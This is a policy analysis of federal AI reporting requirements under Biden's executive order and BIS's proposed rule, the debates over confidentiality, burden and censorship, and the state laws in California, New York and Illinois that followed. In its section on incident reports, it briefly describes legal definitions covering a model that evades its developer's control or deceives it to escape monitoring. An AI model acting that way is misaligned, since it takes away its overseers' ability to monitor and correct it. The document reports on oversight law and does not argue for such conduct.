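Representative Nancy Mace quoted the phrase "target list" at her March 2024 hearing and applied it to both espionage and attacks on infrastructure. Villasenor had used it only for computing clusters and did not discuss red-team results, but his reasoning extends to them. A report on the dangerous tasks a model can perform and the safeguards that failed in testing would help an attacker decide which model to steal or misuse.

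Villasenor argued that the government could not be trusted with such files. He cited a breach at the Office of Personnel Management in the mid-2010s, in which a foreign state reportedly took information on tens of millions of people. He also cited a cyberattack on Maine's state government that had exposed the data of about 1.3 million people, in a state with just under 1.4 million residents. Mace cited a breach at the Commerce Department itself, the 2023 hack of Raimondo's email. Microsoft, which hosted the account, linked the hackers to China.

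None of these breaches involved BIS's industry surveys, and a breach of one official's email is weak evidence of how secure a separate database would be. But under the proposed rule, companies would have sent BIS their quarterly notices by email, though only to announce planned training runs and clusters. BIS had not decided how to collect or store the detailed answers, which it called "extremely sensitive" in the Federal Register, and asked the public for advice.

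The objection is stronger for details of how companies protect their model weights, which they rarely publish, than for information about their data centers. Companies announce many of their largest data centers themselves, so an adversary could compile much of a target list without hacking anyone.

Villasenor advised the Commerce Department to assume that foreign states would steal whatever it collected, and therefore to accept very general answers. But under the standing survey rules reproduced in its *Industrial Base Surveys*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats an answer as noncompliant if it contains only aggregate information where the question asked for specifics. Nor can a company refuse to answer because it has signed a non-disclosure agreement, for example with an outside testing firm.

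BIS could have followed Villasenor's advice by asking more general questions, but it would have learned less. If a company said only that it followed good security practice, officials would not know whether a foreign intelligence service could steal its model weights.

### What Section 705(d) protects

BIS responded to the fear of exposure by pointing to Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which makes it a crime to willfully disclose information that companies submit in confidence. Under its rules, BIS treats every survey answer as confidential, even if the company does not ask it to. The president's power to lift the ban on disclosure in the interest of national defense has passed to the head of BIS, as the agency explained in the Federal Register (2015) when it issued its survey rules. The official in charge of collecting the reports could therefore also have decided to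 release them.

These protections do more to prevent leaks by officials than theft by outsiders. The text of Section 705(d) sets no standard for how the government must store the information. BIS explained in 2015 that "confidential" in this context does not mean classified, so Section 705(d) alone did not require officials to keep the reports on classified networks.

R Street's *Cybersecurity Implications of the White House's AI Executive Order* asked who would have access to the reports and whether officials might use them against the companies that submitted them. Section 705(d) does not clearly answer either question. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that expressly barred disclosing information gathered by the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency, to most other federal agencies. Congress deleted that paragraph in 1992. The remaining text forbids officials to publish or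 disclose confidential information but does not specify whether they may share it within the government. Biden had told companies to inform "the Federal Government", not just the Commerce Department.

There is no known theft or leak of the answers to the January 2024 survey. This is limited evidence that the information was safe, because BIS completed just one round of reporting and a skilled spy would try to leave no trace.

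### The value of early warning

Villasenor saw "no inherent need" for the government to build databases about privately held AI models and computing assets. One reason to build them is early warning. If a company's tests show that its new model can find flaws in widely used software, the agencies that defend federal networks and power grids could start fixing those flaws before attackers have a similar tool. Without a reporting requirement, officials learn of the danger only if the company chooses to tell them.

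BIS relied on a narrower version of this argument. It wanted test results mainly to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used AI, and it did not promise to alert the agencies that defend civilian networks. Its timetable also worked better for advance notice of training runs than for warnings about test results. A company that tested a model in June and released it in early July might not have had to report the results until August, because its next notice was due on 15 July and it then had 30 days to answer BIS's questions.

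Confidentiality could also make the reports less useful as early warnings. If Section 705(d) kept the reports inside BIS, companies would be better protected, but the officials best placed to act on a warning might never receive it. A clear rule on sharing reports between agencies could have dealt with this, but BIS did not propose one.

Trump later accepted part of the case for early warning. His June 2026 order gives defenders preferential access to advanced cyber capabilities while trying to delay adversaries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*.

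### Political pressure on AI models

The twenty Republican attorneys general feared that officials would make AI models suppress certain answers and justify it as fighting "disinformation", according to the passages of their letter that Fox News quoted. They urged NIST not to "push a partisan agenda of censorship".

At the March 2024 hearing, Adam Thierer of R Street warned of "jawboning", in which officials informally pressure private companies to restrict speech. For example, an official might learn from a red-team report that a model readily writes false claims about vaccines, and then urge its developer to block them. The developer might comply to stay on good terms with the government, leaving no formal order to challenge in court. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute added that people might stop using AI tools to express views they thought the government disliked.

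The attorneys general had in mind a lawsuit that two of their states, Missouri and Louisiana, had already brought against the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the states lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure had been lawful. A month earlier, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, the court had unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views. A developer under pressure therefore had a constitutional argument, but proving coercion could be difficult.

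The text of the order offers some support for the critics' fear. Biden listed disinformation among the harms of AI in his opening section, though he did not mention it in Section 4.2. An official who wanted to ask about it could have cited the vague phrase about influencing "real or virtual events". The order's definition of red-teaming also included tests for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", but under the order companies would have had to report such tests only if NIST's guidance covered them. BIS kept the definition in its proposed rule but dropped the reference to the guidance. Mace's question in March about test results on politics or religion overstated what the order required, but by September it would have been a reasonable question for BIS.

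Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings, the Democrats' witness, replied that the other panelists were confusing surveillance with accountability. The distinction is fair, since red-team reports would have described how a model behaved in tests, not what its users typed. Chilson's worry about users therefore did not closely match what the order required. But the distinction does not address Thierer's worry about pressure on developers. If the reports were secret, the public could not easily tell whether officials were holding a company to account or pressuring it.

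Turner Lee's other answers did not help her case. Mace asked whether the government should be "the ultimate arbiter" of disinformation and social harm in AI systems, and Turner Lee said yes, provided civil society and industry took part. She also went further than the order by agreeing that developers should hand over all their test results, including those on politics or religion, "especially in high stakes".

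Discourse Magazine, an online journal of the free-market Mercatus Center, gave a more convincing reply. It pointed out that the reports would go to BIS, a national security agency rather than a consumer watchdog. BIS had little reason to care about a chatbot's political opinions. However, the magazine also expected the data to inform new regulation, and BIS's priorities would matter less if other agencies could see the reports.

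No company has publicly complained that officials used its January 2024 answers to make it change a model's responses. The attorneys general feared what the reporting duty might allow, and Trump ended the duty after there had been little time to see whether officials would use it that way.

### A precedent for other technologies

Mace also asked whether a president could use the same justification to demand sensitive plans and data from companies "in any emerging technology field". Thierer and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said yes, and Chilson complained that Biden had offered "no limiting principle". Turner Lee replied that Congress had failed to act, which explained Biden's choice but not what would restrain a later president.

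But the government already had this power over other technologies. Under survey rules it issued in 2015, BIS could demand information about research, manufacturing processes and business strategy from any organization connected with the industry it was studying, including universities and suppliers several steps removed from the final product. BIS received only two public comments when it proposed those rules, and one was unrelated.

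The AI reporting duties set a precedent mainly through the kind of information they covered and how often companies had to supply it. A president could have cited these duties to justify requiring biotechnology companies to report regularly on the dangers they had found in their own products.

Chilson was right that Biden's order did not state a limit, but the DPA and BIS's rules contain a few. BIS must define an inquiry's purpose and avoid duplicating existing data, and the White House budget office reviews each survey to check that its questions are necessary. These limits are fairly weak, because BIS defines its own purposes and planned to run the AI reporting under an approval it already held for industry surveys.

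BIS's own proposal gave the critics some support. The agency widened the reporting duty by adding a catch-all category for other information about safety or national security risks, and it attributed that category to Section 4.2 of the order, where Biden had not included it.

In written testimony, Huddleston also warned the order's supporters not to assume that only people who shared their views would use the new authority. Biden's supporters had reason to take this seriously after Trump's Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in February 2026.

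### How accurately critics described the duties

Critics sometimes described the duties as heavier than they were. Besides Mace and Huddleston, the Utah Attorney General complained of "mandatory testing and reporting requirements", and a paper from the Mercatus Center described Section 4.2 as imposing testing.

| Critic's description | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
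|---|---|---|
| Mace: companies must share secrets "on a daily basis" | Reports "on an ongoing basis" | A notice every quarter, then answers within 30 days |
| Mace: companies must report if they are "even considering" new AI systems | Companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", potential dual-use foundation models | Training runs above 10^26 operations planned within six months |
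| Huddleston: "government run" red-teaming | Results of tests based on NIST's guidance | Results of "relevant" tests |
| Utah Attorney General: "mandatory testing" | No express duty to test | No express duty to test |

Elsewhere in the hearing, Mace accurately said that companies would report "regularly" and "on an ongoing basis". Biden had set no schedule and no end date, so she was right that the duty had "no logical sunset". Her remark about companies "even considering" new systems was too broad, because the order covered only very powerful models, though a company did have to report before such a model existed.

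In the part of the order closest to Huddleston's description, which is outside Section 4.2, Biden told the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological and other threats. But he did not require companies to submit their models to those tests.

The claim about mandatory testing has more support in the text. In the interim clause, Biden asked only for the results of tests "that the company has conducted". He left those words out of the permanent clause, which called for a finished model's results in tests based on NIST's guidance. A company that had run no such tests could have replied that it had nothing to report, but an official might have insisted that the clause assumed it would run them. BIS seemed to favor the milder reading, since it repeated the words "that the company has conducted" when it explained its proposed rule, though it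 did not include them in the rule's text.

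## How heavy was the burden, and what did commenters want changed?

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that its quarterly reporting system would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. It thought zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and described them all in the Federal Register as "well-resourced technology companies". The Commerce Department's chief counsel for regulation certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small businesses or other small organizations.

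Several trade groups disputed the estimate in public comments the following month and asked for less frequent reports. Other commenters wanted BIS to collect much more.

### What 5,000 hours would have cost

If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year on it, or roughly two months of one person's time. BIS did not estimate the cost of those hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, which allows for engineers and lawyers, the 15 companies would together spend $1 million a year, or about $67,000 each.

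AI developers spend far more than that on their models. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, about 7,500 times one company's yearly reporting cost. Grok 4 was unusually large, but even for a training run a fifth as expensive, reporting would have added less than 0.1% to the cost. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, agreed with BIS that the reporting cost was minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running computing clusters.

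The burden looks heavier compared with other surveys by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A company needs 11 hours on average to complete one of those, according to *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 BIS filing with the White House budget office. An AI developer would have spent about 30 times as long each year. BIS usually asks for routine business data that companies already have on their computers, while red-team results need substantial explanation.

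In the same filing, BIS valued respondents' time at $57.78 an hour, the pay of a fairly senior civil servant. At that rate, the AI reports would cost the 15 companies a total of about $289,000 a year, but most AI engineers and corporate lawyers are paid more than that hourly rate.

### The trade groups' objections to the estimate

CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, wrote in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and also found the figure too low. It explained that a company would have to coordinate the people who manage its computing infrastructure, build its models, run its red-team tests and forecast its customers' demand for computing, along with the lawyers who support them. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), reported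 that its members' experience also suggested the figure was too low.

These groups probably knew more than BIS about how long the work would take, since some of their members may have answered the January survey. But they had an incentive to favor a high estimate, and none of the three offered its own.

Peko Wan, who helps run Pundi X, which lets shops accept cryptocurrency, put the staff cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year, according to PYMNTS's *Proposed Commerce Dept AI Rule Could Hike Costs for Small Businesses*. The article does not show how Wan reached those numbers. If they apply to each company, they equal the cost of between one and two full-time employees at $200 an hour.

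Rinehart (2025) used chatbots to estimate the burden in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart told three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed in the first year. Claude estimated 1,140 hours, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. Rinehart concluded that official figures for the BIS rule and two Californian rules were systematically too low, but ChatGPT's estimate for the BIS rule was below the official figure and Grok's was only slightly above it. The chatbots' estimates also weren't based on experience of getting a company's lawyers to approve an answer.

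Rinehart makes a better point about how agencies produce such estimates. A 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies often base the estimates on an analyst's judgment and rarely check them. The errors it found included both overestimates and underestimates.

Even if BIS's estimate had been several times too low, it would have made little difference to a company that trains frontier models. Spending 1% of Grok 4's estimated training cost on reporting would have taken 25,000 hours a year, which is 75 times BIS's average and the work of about 12 full-time employees.

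### Costs beyond the paperwork

BIS published a single total without dividing it by task, so it is unclear how much time the total included for follow-up questions. Answering them could have taken up much of the year. If BIS sent its questions on the day it received a notice, returned the answers once as incomplete and then asked for clarification, the company's deadlines of 30, 14 and seven days would add up to 51 days, more than half of a quarter. BIS could also keep returning incomplete answers.

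The total also depended on questions that BIS had not yet written. SIIA's comment suggests that in the January survey BIS asked about models' scores on general benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators and when a company would pause development. SIIA wanted more room for explanation, because companies often put safeguards in the application people use rather than in the model itself. Open-ended answers would have been more accurate, but they usually take longer to write.

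Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, so any delay would have come from the demands on their own staff. The people who test a model for dangerous capabilities would also have had to explain the results to BIS. Lawyers would have checked the answers carefully, since willful refusal to comply was a crime.

Some companies may have worried more about what the government would do with the reports. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024) advised that the rule would not itself restrict AI development but could lead to further regulation of cross-border AI activities. A company that expected this might reasonably have seen the reports as the start of a larger burden. The hours spent on a questionnaire don't measure that cost, but it is real to an investor.

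### Withdrawal or lighter terms

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the reporting requirements. It repeated the legal objections it had raised since 2023, which no change to the schedule or the questions would have resolved. Its analyst Thomas Kimbrell also warned of "unnecessary red tape" and wanted the government to collaborate with companies instead.

The Chamber, CCIA and SIIA did not dispute BIS's authority. CCIA wrote in support of BIS's efforts to ensure that powerful models were safe and reliable, and SIIA thought the agency's experience with export controls suited it to the task. The Chamber was less supportive and thought BIS had not justified quarterly reports, but it proposed annual ones and offered to help make the system workable.

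This difference probably reflects the groups' positions as much as their principles. Even a narrower rule would have set the precedent on emergency powers that the foundation feared. The trade groups represent companies that would have to deal with BIS for years, on export controls as well as AI, and that had little to gain from calling its rule illegal. They may not have accepted BIS's reading of the law, even though they didn't challenge it.

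AI developers asked for lighter terms too. In October 2024 Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI summarized their comments in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI went somewhat further, asking BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. That wording comes almost directly from Section 4.2 and would have stopped BIS from using the reports for the wider purposes critics feared.

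According to Bullock, no leading developer objected to mandatory reporting as such. Bullock found this unsurprising, since the developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. A wish to burden smaller rivals is a weak explanation for their position, because BIS did not expect the rule to cover small companies.

Bullock also answered Kimbrell's preference for collaboration. Under the proposed rule, BIS would have chosen the questions and could have enforced its demand for answers, whereas a company making a voluntary commitment decides what to share and when.

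### How often companies should report

Several research and advocacy groups supported the quarterly schedule or wanted BIS to add to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, thought important decisions could be made between reports. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) raised the same concern about sudden breakthroughs. Chaudhry (2024) asked for early notice of capabilities that a company had not expected its model to have, in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

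| Commenter | Regular reports | Other requests on timing |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Once a year | None |
| CCIA | Once or twice a year | 60 days to answer questions, instead of 30 |
| SIIA | Once or twice a year | None |
| Anthropic, according to Bullock | Twice a year | More time to answer questions |
| Center for AI Policy | Every quarter | None |
| MIRI | Every quarter | Prompt notice of unplanned training runs, for example within one business week |
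| Chaudhry | Every quarter | Notice of unforeseen model behavior within one week |

The two sides were closer than their requests suggest. Each report would have covered the following six months, so a company reporting every quarter would have described many of its planned runs twice. Reports every six months would still have covered the whole year. The main risk was that a company might decide on a large run just after filing, start it immediately and not have to report it for almost six months. Requiring prompt notice of unplanned runs, as MIRI requested, would have dealt with that and could have made twice-yearly reports acceptable to many of the rule's supporters.

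Annual reports would have worked less well because each would have covered only the next six months, leaving half the year uncovered. BIS could have asked companies to look 12 months ahead, but MIRI pointed out that developers already struggled to predict six months ahead.

The Chamber, CCIA and SIIA also asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already described. BIS had partly answered this in the explanation published with the rule, which said that companies with nothing to add could submit a simple notification. But under the rule's text, only companies with no reportable activities could do so. Adding a sentence to extend this option to unchanged clusters and models would have removed much of the repetitive work with almost no burden on BIS.

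### Requests for more information

MIRI proposed a long list of further questions for BIS to ask, about each cluster's chips and electricity use, new training techniques, companies' internal forecasts of AI progress, employees who had recently left, and drills for shutting down a dangerous model. Chaudhry wanted the raw data from red-team tests, because an average can hide a rare but catastrophic result. He also asked for anonymized profiles of the testers, so that officials could judge their expertise and conflicts of interest, and for a national registry of large collections of AI chips.

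Some of these requests would have made the reports much more useful. A company could truthfully report that a model had failed to help testers plan a biological attack without mentioning that none of the testers was a biologist. But answering all of MIRI's questions would almost certainly have taken a company more than 333 hours a year, and the rule's catch-all category would have let BIS ask most of them, so the trade groups had good reason to want a fixed questionnaire. SIIA added that too much data could leave BIS unable to find what mattered.

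Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, asked BIS to consider questions about training data and tests for bias, and hoped BIS could make some of the answers available. Bias was well outside the four red-team subjects in Section 4.2, so the request gives some support to critics who feared that a survey about national defense would expand into other areas.

Chaudhry and IAPS both wanted BIS to hear from people other than the companies' official representatives. Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel for employees, who might find a dangerous capability first and disagree with how their employer described it. IAPS proposed a voluntary channel that would also be open to outside parties. These channels would have addressed a weakness in the proposed rule, which relied on each company's own account of its tests, without adding to the companies' paperwork.

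Commenters on both sides thought BIS should improve its security. SIIA warned that an encrypted email attachment offers little protection if the sender emails the password separately and an intruder can read the inbox. It suggested a secure online portal, while the Center for AI Policy proposed an encrypted file-sharing platform. The trade groups also wanted BIS to confirm that the public could not obtain the reports through Freedom of Information Act requests.

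Commenters disagreed more about who in government should see the answers. MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy, with the tightest for details of security and training methods. Its proposal would have sent the results of dangerous-capability tests to the AI Safety Institute without making them public. IAPS wanted BIS to set criteria for passing urgent findings to other bodies. But each additional recipient would have given hackers another target.

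### Would reporting have driven developers away?

Kimbrell predicted that the requirements would "deter innovation". Efrain Ruh of the software company Digitate told PYMNTS that they would be hardest on small and mid-size companies that could not afford a reporting team. Ruh also expected some companies to "relocate" by changing their hosting provider or moving to a country with less regulation. Houbing Herbert Song, an engineer quoted in the same article, replied that regulation is only one of many factors in such a decision, and not the most important.

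American developers could not have avoided reporting by changing hosting provider. The proposed rule also covered American companies' foreign branches, and a developer that rented a cluster in Canada for a large training run would still have had to report the run. To avoid reporting, it would probably have needed to run the project through a separate foreign company and keep its own American staff out of it, which would have cost far more than filling in a questionnaire.

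The 2024 thresholds posed little risk to small companies. BIS's definition of a small business was imperfect because it relied on revenue and number of employees, and an AI start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors before it earns much. But a start-up that could pay for 10^26 operations could also pay for the reports. Mozilla raised a more plausible concern, that the rule might discourage small developers such as volunteers and nonprofits who did not realize they were exempt. Mozilla asked for clear guidance on open-source projects and on when an idea became a "planned" activity. It also asked BIS to review the thresholds every six months so that they continued to cover only frontier models.

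By the time these comments reached BIS, the order had been in effect for almost a year and the mandatory survey for more than eight months. The Chamber, CCIA and SIIA all drew on their members' experience, but none named a project that a company had canceled, delayed or moved abroad because of the reporting duties. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation did not name one either when it announced its comment. Companies had told the Commerce Department about plans to train powerful models, so the duty to report had not stopped them from making such plans.

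A single survey was a fairly weak test of the critics' prediction, since quarterly reports would have demanded more of companies. Figures for total AI investment would not show whether the critics were right either, because much larger changes in chip prices and demand for AI would obscure a cost of this size. The critics based their case that reporting would chill innovation on its possible effects, and they offered no evidence that it had already done so.

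## Which reporting duties returned in state law and in bills before Congress?

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending the federal reporting duties, but within a year the order's compute threshold was in force again as California law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law would "both boost innovation and protect public safety".

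State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047, which combined the order's threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. SB 1047 would have gone well beyond reporting, for instance by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he doubted that a model's size and cost showed how dangerous it was. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and the legislature cited their report in SB 53, which kept the threshold but focused on transparency.

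New York's legislature passed its own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and had agreed with the legislature to change it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the text with California's wording. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

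### The threshold and the companies it covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same measure as in Biden's order. Like BIS in its proposed rule, the legislature counted later fine-tuning towards the total. It left out the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data. It also left out the test of whether a model performs well at dangerous tasks, so a developer only has to count operations to know whether it is covered.

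The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to the large ones. This partly addresses the concern that reporting would crush small companies, but it also lets well-funded start-ups avoid the heavier duties and the penalties if they train a very large model before their revenue passes $500 million.

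New York's RAISE Act originally combined the compute threshold with a training-cost threshold of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act uses California's revenue test instead.

| | Section 4.2 and the proposed rule | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as amended, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
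| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties |
| Regular reports to government | Proposed: quarterly notices of planned training runs and clusters, then answers to questions | Summaries of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The same summaries, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
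| Reports of serious incidents | None | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison for willful refusal | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The amendment greatly reduced New York's fines. They had been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

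### Notice of training and of computing clusters

Neither state requires a developer to announce a training run before it starts. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it begins training a model above the threshold, but it doesn't have to publish anything about that model until release. A large developer that uses the model internally before then may have to mention it in a quarterly summary of risks. BIS would have learned of the same model up to six months before training began.

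New York comes closest to requiring advance notice. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026). The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The company must renew the statement every two years and help pay for administering the law. The statement does not have to mention any planned training run.

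This is stricter than Section 4.2 in one respect, because Section 4.2 never made a filing a condition of training a model. It is closer to the "permission based approval process" that Representative McMorris Rodgers feared in 2023, although the company only has to file the statement and pay its share.

The duty to report computing clusters has not returned. Neither law requires any reports from a cloud provider that has an enormous cluster but trains no models of its own. The states dropped the reports on clusters and training plans, which had fitted the Defense Production Act best, and kept a version of the red-team results, some of which had fitted it least. This gives a little support to critics who thought Biden's reporting requirements had more to do with safety policy than with defense supply. But states do not manage the country's defense industry, so they would have had little use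 for a list of clusters.

### Model weights and test results

Biden wanted companies to tell the government confidentially how they guarded their model weights. In California and New York, a large developer must instead describe its protections in a public document called a frontier AI framework. The framework also covers how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it decides whether to release a model. The company must review it at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days.

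Both legislatures limited the provision on weights to "unreleased" ones, so a company does not have to protect a model it has already published. Both also let developers redact details that would endanger their cybersecurity, their trade secrets, public safety or national security, provided they keep the full version for five years. A redacted public document is less useful to thieves than the government file that John Villasenor feared they would steal, but it also gives officials less information, and they do not automatically receive the full version.

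The duty to report test results has returned as a requirement to publish summaries. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Many companies can do this in the system cards they already publish, because both laws allow the summary to be part of a larger document.

The legislatures defined catastrophic risk more narrowly than Biden defined the dangers in his order. Under their definition, a model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Helping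 a human hacker find and exploit software flaws seems to fall outside this list, though such help was one of Biden's main concerns. The legislatures also left out the order's vague language about influencing "real or virtual events", which removed the risk that officials would use it to ask about political speech.

Both states require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a company that promises to test for certain capabilities breaks the law if it doesn't. Neither state wrote its own testing standard. Section 4.2 did not make a company's voluntary promises binding.

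### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Unlike Biden's order, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents. In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

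Incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Unauthorized access to a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a company that lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service might not have to tell either state. Section 4.2 required companies to report their defenses against such a theft.

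The laws establish who else may see the reports, which BIS left open. In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the federal government after strongly considering the risks to security and trade secrets. The office must restrict the summaries of internal risks to people who need them. The public cannot obtain either kind of report through a records request. The New York State Senate included similar rules.

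California also protects employees who assess or manage serious risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The channel resembles the confidential one that Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute asked BIS to create in 2024. New York's final text has no such protection for employees, as MultiState notes.

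### One national product, several state laws

State legislatures do not need the Defense Production Act to regulate companies that do business in their states. Elected lawmakers passed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the complaint that a president had bypassed Congress does not apply to these laws. The main objection to state law is that a developer selling the same model in all fifty states could face fifty sets of rules.

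On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described as part of "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". The law follows much of California's and New York's, protects whistleblowers and is the first state law to require annual audits by an independent third party. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The center welcomed the Illinois audits because they check whether companies keep their own promises.

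By contrast, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. This seems the better description for frontier developers so far, because a company can adopt New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere and commission a single audit that satisfies Illinois, whose framework and audit duties start in January 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have largely followed it.

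The patchwork argument is stronger as a forecast, because definitions that match today could diverge within a few years. California must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the compute and revenue tests, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. New York's new office can write rules and may add reporting duties. Both states may accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard, although New York would still require copies.

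### Attempts to override the states

Advocates of light regulation wanted Congress to prevent this trend. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Adam Thierer of R Street, who had urged Congress in 2024 to override state AI laws, supported the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, after state officials from both parties and child-safety groups had objected. SB 53 became law three months later.

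Trump tried again with Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. It also threatened some states' broadband funding. Commerce was to identify laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. A First Amendment challenge threatens SB 53 more than it would have threatened Section 4.2, because California makes companies publish their frameworks, while BIS would have kept their answers secret.

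In the order, Trump told the chair of the Federal Communications Commission, an independent agency, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. He had cancelled one set of federal reporting duties less than a year earlier.

SB 53 stayed in force despite the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois enacted its law seven months later. The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House issued as a framework in March 2026. Under the framework, Congress would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States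 would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety. Congress has not enacted the proposal.

### Reporting bills in Congress

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill uses the threshold of 10^26 operations and would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model, and give the department their code, training data and model weights on request. Those who deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. Section 4.2 had required none of those materials and had left companies free to release their models. The bill has not become law.

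In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had questioned Raimondo about the Defense Production Act in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as covering subjects from workforce training to international standards. The table of contents in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) also lists a report on the security of model weights and data centers.

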